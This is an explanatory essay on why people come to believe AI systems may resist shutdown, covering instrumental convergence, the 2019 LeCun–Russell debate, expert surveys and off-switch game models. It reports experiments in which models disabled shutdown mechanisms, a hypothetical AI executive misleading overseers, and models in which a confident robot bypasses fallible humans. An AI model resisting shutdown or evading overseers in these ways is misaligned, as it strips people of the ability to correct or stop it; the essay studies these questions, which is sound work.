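# What Persuades People That AI Systems May Resist Being Shut Down

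## The claim that AI systems may resist shutdown, and how a change of mind is measured

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that keeps people from ordering its shutdown, or keeps the order from taking effect. Since 2007 some researchers have argued that capable systems will tend to behave this way even if nobody gives them a wish to survive, because a system that is off cannot finish its task. For a long time the case rested on argument alone. Mathematical models came later, followed by tests on working systems. Chin (2026) points out in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that three years earlier there was no experimental evidence either way.

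People who know this material hold very different opinions about it, and it is unclear which parts, if any, changed their minds. Finding out requires an exact statement of the belief and a way to tell whether a person's belief has changed.

### Staying on as a means to something else

Instrumental self-preservation means that a system avoids shutdown because continued operation helps it reach some other goal, even if it does not value survival at all. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used filing a tax return as an example of a means that serves almost any end. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but a baker and a marine biologist both do because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their work. Someone who knew nothing about either of them could have predicted that they would file. Staying in operation would likewise help a system pursue almost any goal.

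The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) had made the argument earlier in *The Basic AI Drives*, which was printed the following February in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. The printed version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. Omohundro claimed that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

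The argument defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A chess robot can't play chess once it has been switched off, so an action that lets people switch it off scores very badly by its own standard, and it will choose a different one. Omohundro (2009) added in a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, that this holds whatever the system's goal and however it is built.

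Real systems don't fit this definition neatly, and Omohundro borrowed an answer from economics. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by its own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such faults, and the more it removes, the more it behaves like the consistent goal-pursuer in the argument. The argument depends heavily on this step. If a system cannot rewrite itself, something else would have to remove the faults, and training is the obvious candidate. Chin reports a suggestion from Palisade Research, a group that tests models for this behaviour, that rewarding a model for correct final answers in mathematics and coding may also teach it to work around obstacles.

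Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge, and people do some things, such as filing taxes, without feeling an urge to. He instead proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His list of such means includes self-preservation and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

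Bostrom's argument has conditions that popular versions tend to leave out. The agent's goal has to extend some way into the future, and the agent has to be intelligent enough to notice that being around later would help achieve it. Software can also duplicate itself, so a program may have little reason to protect one running copy if another with the same goals will carry on. Omohundro conceded exceptions too, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. Gallow later used decision theory to check the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*. Assuming that an agent's basic desires are drawn at random, Gallow found a bias towards preserving those desires, which agrees with Bostrom, and a bias towards options that leave less to chance.

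*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the core of the argument into one line. Let $\pi_{\text{cont}}$ be a plan that keeps the system running, $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ a plan that accepts interruption, $h$ everything that has happened so far, and $V$ the value of a plan by the system's own criterion. The criterion favours staying on when

$$V(\pi_{\text{cont}} \mid h) > V(\pi_{\text{stop}} \mid h).$$

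Writing the argument this way shows where it can fail. The task may already be finished, another system may be ready to take over, or the criterion may put a high value on accepting an authorised interruption. Even where the inequality holds, it describes only a preference. To resist, the system must also have an available action that would affect the shutdown, and take it.

A system that valued survival for its own sake would resist shutdown even after finishing its task, or when a better successor was ready to take over, whereas a system that valued only the task would have no reason to resist in either case. An experimenter can therefore distinguish these explanations by varying how much shutdown would interfere with the task.

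A system can also resist shutdown because it has misread its instructions. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, read the written reasoning of a Gemini model that had bypassed a shutdown notice while doing easy sums. The model often treated the notice as part of a puzzle. They compared it to a player in an escape room who spots the key to the next door and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early. Most players would assume that the voice is part of the game. When they made clear that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. When they asked models to shut down only after finishing the task, the models complied every time.

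Telling these causes apart is hard in practice. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it set out to measure, covered all of it, and would carry over to real use. Two of the studies concerned self-preservation. The team rated that evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade of its quality rather than an estimate of probability. They concluded that the evidence cannot yet separate instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so its conclusions are about older models.

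### Three claims that people run together

The matching design task, called the shutdown problem or the off-switch problem, is to build a capable system that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent the request. The task is hard because the system must be capable, whereas a system that could do nothing would never interfere with its off switch.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares several versions of the problem. Elliott Thornley's version also forbids a system to bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that condition, since a system whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. He then splits the case from experiments into steps, which amount to three claims:

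- The existence claim: some current AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
- The prediction claim: some leading future systems will do so too unless somebody does something substantial to prevent it.
- The catastrophe claim: some of those future systems will do so even when their acts would lead to catastrophe, which for Thorstad means human extinction or a loss just as permanent.

Anyone who accepts the catastrophe claim has to accept the prediction claim, because a system that resists shutdown in a catastrophe resists it in some situation. The reverse is not true, so someone can consistently assign probabilities of 95% to the existence claim, 80% to the prediction claim and 2% to the catastrophe claim. Thorstad expects opponents to grant the first two claims and dispute the catastrophe claim. The word "sceptic" therefore means very little unless the writer specifies which claim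 the person doubts.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. This is good support for the claim that AI systems may resist shutdown, but nobody stood to get hurt in these tests, and the models had little reason not to resist. Thorstad argues that a system may have many goals at once, so staying on can serve one of them and still go against the set as a whole, if the set includes respect for what people want. A catastrophe would also make many goals much harder to achieve. For example, a system that keeps a shipping company's accounts needs shipping to continue.

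Defenders of the catastrophe claim can reply that future systems may give human welfare no weight, or too little to matter. Thorstad accepts that this would close the gap in their argument, but objects that it is a strong premise which the convergence argument does not establish. He makes a similar objection to the mathematical proofs. His objection seems right, but it shows only that the argument is incomplete, and the conclusion may still be true.

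Uuk and colleagues observe that researchers may be unable to responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. Nobody can run a trial in which a system really might end civilisation, for example. Direct experimental support for the catastrophe claim would therefore be missing whether the claim were true or false, so its absence should count for little either way.

### Why one demonstration moves people differently

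Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Write $p$ for a person's probability for a claim beforehand, $a$ for the probability of seeing the result if the claim is true, and $b$ for the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. After seeing the result, the person's probability should be

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

Two people who both give the catastrophe claim a probability of 1% can update by very different amounts after seeing a model disable its own shutdown script. Suppose both would expect this result with probability 0.9 if the claim were true, but they disagree about $b$, the probability of the result if the claim were false. One thinks today's models do odd things under odd instructions anyway and sets $b$ at 0.6, so their probability for the claim rises to 0.009 divided by 0.603, or about 1.5%. The other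 thinks a system with no dangerous tendency would almost never do this and sets $b$ at 0.05, so their probability rises to 0.009 divided by 0.0585, or about 15%.

Both people watched the same demonstration and did the arithmetic correctly, but one came away ten times as worried as the other. The difference comes entirely from the ratio of $a$ to $b$, which was 1.5 for the first person and 18 for the second. A more dramatic demonstration therefore need not be more persuasive. It helps to lower $b$ by ruling out ordinary explanations, for example by making the instructions impossible to misread.

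A real case appears in the comments under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. One reader wrote that the reasoning behind instrumental convergence is so simple that it would be astonishing if capable systems did not follow it. One of the two authors replied that this was a reasonable belief but had little to do with whether the shutdown test added any evidence. He thought plain instruction-following explained the result completely. The two agreed about what the models had done. In terms of the formula, the reader's $p$ was already close to 1, so no result of this kind could have raised it much. The author considered $a$ and $b$ about equal, so the result could not change his $p$, whatever it was.

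Their disagreement emerged further down. The author said that the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid if people can set a system's goals afresh in each session and have it obey limits written in ordinary language. The reader answered that a system that works out anew in every session why staying on is useful is about as dangerous as one with a fixed goal of its own. Repeating the shutdown test would not have settled this question. Forecasters call such a question a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's view of the larger issue.

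Several demonstrations can add up to stronger evidence, but only if each has its own separate chance of a mundane explanation. Three such results with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would take a person from 1% to about 3.3%. Chin is reassured that three organisations with different set-ups got structurally similar results. Agreement between laboratories makes it less likely that one team's error explains the findings, but it does less to rule out an explanation that covers all the experiments. Uuk and colleagues found that both of the self-preservation studies they graded used artificial crises and pressed a goal on the model, so role-play could still explain each result. If role-play explains one result, it probably explains the next, and the second result then adds very little evidence.

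### How to tell that a mind has changed

The simplest way to measure a change of mind is to ask people a question, show them the material, and ask again. But other things can change their answers, such as news that breaks between the two questions. People who have just read about a danger also have it in mind, and the effect may be gone within days. Some people stick to their first answer to avoid looking fickle, which hides real change. Others drop out, possibly the ones the material annoyed.

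A randomised comparison deals with some of this. The researcher assigns people at random to see the material or not, so news and habit affect both groups alike, and any difference between them can be attributed to the material. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, combined random assignment with questions before and after. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four texts that the survey software picked at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology. The fourth, a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, was the baseline. Answers shifted slightly towards more concern, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect.

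Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were of equal size. Answers to the statements typically varied by about 1.2 points from person to person. With those figures, the final answers of two groups would have to differ by roughly 0.7 points to pass the usual test of significance, which is a very large effect for a five-minute reading. Using each person's earlier answer makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but the study could still have missed a modest effect. Randomised comparisons with experts usually have small samples, because experts are few and busy. Field also notes that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and that he did not follow opinions over time.

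Debate organisers often ask the audience to vote before and after, and declare the side with the larger swing the winner. This method is easy to run and vivid, but it measures persuasion poorly. The audience chose to come, so it may not represent the wider public. A side that starts with 80% of the room can gain at most 20 points, while its opponents can gain 80. Supporters who know the rule can vote "undecided" at the start and then vote for their side at the end. The totals also hide movement in both directions. If ten people switch each way, the swing is zero even though twenty people changed their minds. A vote may also reward the better speaker rather than the better case.

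Another approach is to ask for forecasts conditional on future evidence. The researcher asks a sceptic of the catastrophe claim what probability they would give it if, say, a deployed system were caught copying itself to avoid replacement, and what they would give it otherwise. Some studies of sceptical forecasters have done this. The method shows in advance what a person's view depends on, and the researcher can check the answers for consistency. The two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is, must average to their present forecast. Someone at 1% who gives the event an even chance and says it would take them to 10% has contradicted themselves, since half of 10% is already 5%. The main weakness is that people predict their own reactions badly. Real events also come with details that the question did not mention, and any of these can lead a person to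 decide that the event is not what they had in mind.

Researchers can also ask people why they changed their minds. Only this method gets at reasons, and it can reveal causes that no researcher thought to test, such as a conversation with a colleague. But people do not reliably know what changed their minds. They tend to remember their old opinion as closer to their present one than it was, and when there were several causes, they are likely to name the most respectable, such as having read the proofs rather than having seen everyone in their group start to worry. People who never changed their minds seldom write about it, so a collection of such accounts cannot show how often the same material failed to persuade.

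All of these methods are affected to some degree by respondents giving the answers they think the researcher wants. If people answer questions about AI risk, read an essay on it, and then answer the questions again, most can guess the hoped-for result. Random assignment does not remove the problem, because the alarming essay is what helps people guess, and only one group reads it. A researcher can reduce the problem by including statements that the essay should not affect. Field's list had one on whether some AI systems may deserve moral concern for their own sake. If an essay about off switches changes answers to that statement as much as answers about off switches, people are probably being agreeable. It also helps to ask again a month later under another heading, or to give people something to lose by answering falsely, such as money on a forecast.

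### Being persuaded and understanding the problem

In a short post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the chess argument and could explain it to his friends, while very smart people kept rejecting it, some of them red in the face at his lectures. His story mixes the question of whether people understand the argument with the question of whether they accept it. The nephew could follow the argument, but the story doesn't show whether he could have said when it fails. A person can also understand the argument thoroughly and still not accept its conclusion. Thorstad, for example, sets it out step by step, more carefully than many of its supporters do, but doesn't accept the last step.

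The reverse also happens. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", while 63% said they had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. If both figures count the same people, at least 14% of the sample accepted the conclusion while knowing little or nothing about the best-known argument for it. They may have worked out the argument themselves without knowing its name, or they may have got the idea from films. Their agreement doesn't show which, because someone could agree with the statement whether they thought an AI would have a will to live or would preserve itself only to achieve other goals. On another item, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". A person might reject that statement because of the convergence argument, or because hospitals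 and banks may come to depend on the systems.

Field measured familiarity by asking people to rate their own, and that is weak evidence of understanding. A proper test would ask for work, with questions such as these:

1. A delivery-planning system has no preference about its own survival. Why might it still act to avoid a shutdown at noon?
2. Describe a change to the situation, leaving the system as it is, after which it would have no such reason.
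3. A model keeps working after a shutdown notice. What could an experimenter change to find out whether it had misread the notice?
4. Which of the existence, prediction and catastrophe claims would that experiment support, and which would it leave about where it was?
5. An engineer proposes to reward the system heavily for every shutdown. What might go wrong?

The fifth question is included because the obvious fix, rewarding the system for shutting down, has a flaw. If the reward is large enough, the system has a reason to get itself shut down, and it may misbehave to provoke the order. Someone who sees this understands why shutdown is a problem, whatever probability they put on catastrophe. The questions avoid chess so that nobody can pass by reciting the standard example. Whoever marks the answers should not know which respondents accept the claim.

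## How AI researchers responded to the argument in words

In 2019 several prominent AI researchers debated in a public Facebook thread whether machines would seek to survive. Most already knew the argument, so the thread helps explain why someone might understand it and still reject its conclusion.

### The exchange of 2019

The written response began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Facebook. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so being intelligent does not determine what the goal is. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and that AI systems have no such instinct because they never went through natural selection. They also argue that intelligence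 does not bring a drive to dominate. They give the example of Asian elephants, whose females live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects a clever machine to want power the way an ambitious person does, but it doesn't address the argument from Omohundro and Bostrom, which doesn't rely on a survival instinct. Elliot Olds, a commenter in the thread, pointed out that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with making money.

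Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, had already made the point in Vanity Fair, saying of a robot sent for coffee that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In the thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces, he restated it as a Markov decision process. This standard model of choice consists of situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and a reward. Russell's robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

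Let $q$ be the chance that the human switches the robot off, and let the coffee be worth 1. A robot that leaves the human alone can expect $1 - q$, and a robot that presses the button can expect 1. Pressing is better whenever $q$ is above zero, however small it is. The robot needs no hatred or fear of death. (Russell and colleagues had also published a fuller model, the off-switch game.)

The result assumes that the robot incurs no penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is $c$, the robot gains by pressing only when $q > c$. Much of the disagreement in the thread was about $c$, though nobody wrote it this way. Zador thought it would be high in practice, because humans would retaliate or build protector robots. LeCun thought designers would make it high on purpose, by adding a safeguard to the objective. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would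 be stupid enough to build one. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, found it odd to give a machine the ability to kill without giving it priorities that rank a life above a coffee.

Russell replied that switching off the human was the best solution in his model, as defined, and that objections to other models were beside the point. He was right about the model, but that does not show that real machines would resemble it. His side's better argument on that question came from Richard Mallah, who wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. For example, penalising the robot for pressing the button would not discourage it from locking the door. Mallah added that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

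Zador argued that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone because it could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's point counts against the catastrophe claim, since it gives a reason to expect less violent solutions. But a force field around the off switch is a form of shutdown resistance, so he had inadvertently granted much of what the coffee argument was meant to establish.

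LeCun had a longer list of replies:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on, and people can turn it off.
- Only very stupid designers would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add safeguards later.
- Even a super-intelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack.
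- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The point about finished tasks is correct, but it doesn't help with goals that never finish, such as making money, and people may well need the off switch halfway through a task. Safeguards may also be hard to add later. A robot rewarded only for coffee has the same reason to prevent a change to its objective as to prevent shutdown, because either could mean less coffee. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, made a similar point when he suggested that a future system might block attempts to set its objectives. LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set them, much as one neural network can judge the output of another during training. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained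 against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output.

The two sides drew different conclusions from the same example. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He considered this normal, since companies take measures when bad side effects appear. Russell thought it proved his case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, since it is good evidence that capable people choose bad objectives and that they can sometimes replace them. It is hardly evidence about shutdown, because the software had no means of resisting the change.

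Several people conceded smaller points, but nobody withdrew a main claim. Zador agreed that value alignment, the task of giving machines goals that match human values, is important and unsolved. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard and that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives. Bengio accepted LeCun's point that people have much more control over machines than over other humans.

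LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people might accidentally build a system that had a bad objective they could not change and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio suspected that it was partly about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving value alignment, while Russell would not be. If Bengio was right, they would have disagreed about what to do even if they had agreed on the facts.

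LeCun and Russell also disagreed about whether to take the argument seriously yet. LeCun said that almost no AI system at the time was autonomous, and that without a design for such a machine they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell thought the details were unnecessary because the problem arises for any system that pursues a fixed objective well enough. More argument was unlikely to settle this, because LeCun wanted a machine to examine.

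The thread shows what these people were willing to defend in public, which may differ from what they privately believed. The only person who reported a change of mind was a reader of the transcript who already took alignment seriously. After reading it, this person expected trouble to come from subtle failures, because people would notice obvious ones.

### What 97 researchers said in interviews

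The few famous people who argued on Facebook may not represent their field. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates put the argument to 97 AI researchers and published the material as *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

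Gates asked AI researchers about the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, "and this is dangerous". One version of the question described an AI chief executive whose plans keep failing because people shut it down. It needs human approval, so it writes a one-page memo that leaves out some of the facts. Gates made clear that nobody had given this system a wish to survive.

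Of the 91 people who responded, 55 (60%) said at some point that the argument was valid. But 51 said at some point that it was invalid, so at least 15 said both, and Gates counted them as accepting it. If everyone who ever called the argument invalid is excluded, at most 40 (44%) accepted it. The question also combined two claims, so a researcher who thought the incentive existed but expected people to manage it could honestly have answered either way.

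The two most common objections were that designers would not choose an objective that led to this behaviour, and that humans or other AI systems would provide oversight. LeCun had made both in 2019. They are objections to the claim that the incentive creates danger, so a person can hold them and still agree entirely with Russell about the coffee robot.

Gates also asked some participants whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 of 58 (41%) said yes. That share is almost certainly too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had taken some new action at work because of it.

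These figures give some support to the idea that long conversations change minds, but they are weak evidence about the shutdown argument in particular. In the follow-up, researchers were not asked which belief had changed or in which direction, so one who became more sceptical could truthfully answer yes. The changed belief could also have been about when advanced AI might arrive or whether systems would do what their designers intended, since the interviews covered those topics too. People who had accepted the shutdown argument reported a lasting effect only slightly more often than everyone else, 54% against about 47%, and they were less likely to report taking a new action. There was no comparison group, so some of these researchers might have changed their views anyway during the spring and summer of 2022.

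### Familiarity and concern

Gates explained the argument to people before asking their opinion of it. Field asked the 111 people in his survey how well they already knew the term "instrumental convergence". He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and the share is higher if any of the 63% had heard the name.

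People who knew the term better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Those who knew the term were also less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

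The correlation can't show that familiarity produces concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A third factor could also produce both. For example, someone who expects very capable systems within ten years has reason to worry and to read. Field's results contain a possible sign of this. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" agreed that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, not an argument that such systems will resist shutdown, so knowing the term may simply be a sign that someone spends time with safety researchers.

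Safety researchers made up about 9% of Field's sample, and he recruited most of them through the fellowship in which he did the study. Even a group that small can create a correlation. If they rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, and ratings typically varied by 1.3 points, that gap and the two groups' different answers about catastrophic risk would be enough to produce a correlation of about −0.19. This would be true even if familiarity made no difference within either group. The two-point gap is an assumption, but it seems plausible because the term comes from their own field.

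The three main groups' average answers suggest what they really disagree about. The scale runs from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

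The groups had similar views on self-preservation, and both could imagine a machine with a reason to stay on. They differed much more on whether people would be able to switch it off. There were at most ten safety researchers, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern matches the 2019 thread.

Field's test, which assigned readings at random, comes closer to showing whether the argument causes concern. One of its four texts was an excerpt by Russell about alignment. Participants rated it the most plausible and convincing, but none of the readings clearly changed opinions. One participant complained that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Some of Gates's interviewees had also said they would take an interest in alignment research only after seeing examples of these problems in current systems.

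### Bengio, Hinton and LeCun

LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. All three have the expertise to follow the argument, so ignorance can't explain the difference.

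Bengio already accepted a good part of the argument in 2019. He wrote that he found it hard to deny completely that AI systems might one day defeat attempts to give them harmless objectives. But he thought this was probably not near, and he told another commenter that researchers had intellectual tools that might lead to solutions. He seemed at least as concerned about a person or company using AI to gain too much power. Since he knew the coffee argument and took it seriously without being alarmed, the argument alone can't explain why he later became so much more worried.

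In a later interview with the Guardian, which Dir.bg's *Кръстник на изкуствения интелект* relayed in Bulgarian, Bengio pointed to experiments in which leading models refused to shut down or got around mechanisms for stopping them. He said that people must keep an unconditional ability to switch such systems off, and that this matters more as the systems become more capable and independent. He had already written in 2019 that bad objectives do more damage as tools and organisations become more powerful, but nobody in the thread had cited test results. His earlier argument still matters to his case because it gives a reason to expect that the behaviour won't disappear as models improve. It is harder to say how much each consideration moved him, because a newspaper interview favours concrete examples.

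The balance is harder still to judge for Hinton. Field cites *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that Hinton and Bengio wrote with many colleagues, for their view that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. The title connects the danger to the speed of development. However, a joint article contains what all its authors could agree to sign, so it is poor evidence of what changed any one author's mind.

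In 2026, LeCun gave two separate reasons for his position. One, which he had also given in 2019, is that competent people can prevent the problem through good design. When Forlini asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, he called them "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

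Russell could have said the same about his coffee robot, which also does exactly what its designer asked. LeCun's explanation also fits poorly with what he said in 2019, when he found it hard to believe that people clever enough to build such machines would leave out proper safeguards. By his own account, some of them have now left them out. He does have a reasonable defence, because he also predicted mistakes in 2019 and compared them to those of early jetliners, some of which lost their wings before engineers learned to build them better. An attack on one company doesn't show that a mistake must be fatal to humanity.

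His other reason is technical. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reported that he said at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that large language models are very limited and offer no viable path to human-like intelligence. In Seoul the following month, he added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule over people, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

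In 2019 LeCun said that he understood the coffee argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where brilliant designers choose idiotic objectives. He has never claimed that the argument is invalid, so another proof that a badly designed robot would resist shutdown is unlikely to move him. Faster progress might make him think that dangerous systems are closer, but he could still believe that good engineering would contain them. An agent that broke out of a well-designed sandbox to avoid being switched off would be much harder for him to explain.

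## Mathematical models of the off switch

Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown because its designer gave it one fixed reward and no reason to care about anything else. The verbal argument doesn't make clear how much of the result depends on that choice. A mathematical model makes this easier to see, because modelers must write down every assumption. A reader can then change one and work out whether the robot still resists, though no model can show which machines engineers will build.

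### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell had already co-written *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that may have an incentive to keep its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

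Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the robot waits for the person to decide, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The general result has the same form. Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, $E$ an expected value and $P$ a probability. If the person never errs, waiting beats the robot's next best choice by

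$$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}.$$

The first term is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 8, so waiting is better than the next best option by 6. Both terms are positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help or do harm, so it will wait even if it is 99% sure the action is good. The model has no penalty for waiting, and the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

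Real people make mistakes, and this changes the result. In the table below, a person may mistakenly stop a good action or allow a bad one.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | How often the person errs | Act at once | Switch off | Wait | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | never | −2 | 0 | 6 | wait |
| 60% | 1 time in 10 | −2 | 0 | 4.6 | wait |
| 60% | 1 time in 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | switch off |
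| 97% | 1 time in 10 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.67 | act |
| 100% | 1 time in 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | act |

If a person errs half the time, their decisions are no better than chance, so the robot learns nothing by waiting for them. A robot that is certain of its judgement also learns nothing by waiting, and it loses something whenever the person wrongly stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot has a reason to bypass anyone except a person who never errs. They don't think this is always bad. For example, if a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

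The result is more worrying for a robot that learns. It may begin 60% confident and become more confident as it gains experience. With these payoffs, once its confidence passes about 95%, it stops deferring to a person who errs one time in ten. The robot defers based on how its own judgement compares with the person's, so it may stop deferring as it improves. People can slow this down by being careful when the stakes are high, because a robot has more reason to defer to someone who errs mainly when little is at stake, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled. Making the robot very uncertain doesn't solve the problem because, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains, a robot that is too uncertain will be too inefficient to be useful.

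This result supports both sides of the 2019 debate. It supports Russell's warning about machines that take their objective for granted, since they will generally have a reason to disable the switch. It also supports LeCun's belief that a better design can remove that reason. However, the model assumes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the person, and it doesn't show how to build one.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

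Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, studied what would be best for an agent whose goal nobody had specified. Turner, Smith and colleagues wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) with the public dispute in mind. The 2021 version cites Zador and LeCun's opinion piece and the Facebook thread for the view that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine the machines as human.

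Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among three. Each of the four outcomes has a value drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

Turner's theorem doesn't need the random draw. If any four different values, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, are assigned to the outcomes in every possible order, the highest value falls on shutdown in only 6 of the 24 orders. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They prove that when any goal's values are shuffled among the outcomes, the versions favouring shutdown never outnumber those favouring something else. In their Pac-Man example, a player with a goal unrelated to the score would still usually do best by avoiding the ghosts, because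 a living player can reach thousands of final positions.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must follow an optimal policy, always taking the best available action for its goal, in a world that it can fully observe and that has a finite number of situations. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so the distant future matters as much as the present. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare shutdown with whatever came immediately after staying on. If only one situation could follow staying on, the agent would be as likely to prefer shutdown as to prefer staying on.

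Power here means how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many goals. If each outcome's value is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, an agent that has shut down can expect a value of 1/2, while one that can pick the best of three outcomes can expect 3/4. Gaining power isn't always worthwhile. In one environment in the paper's appendix, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because for the others it is a detour.

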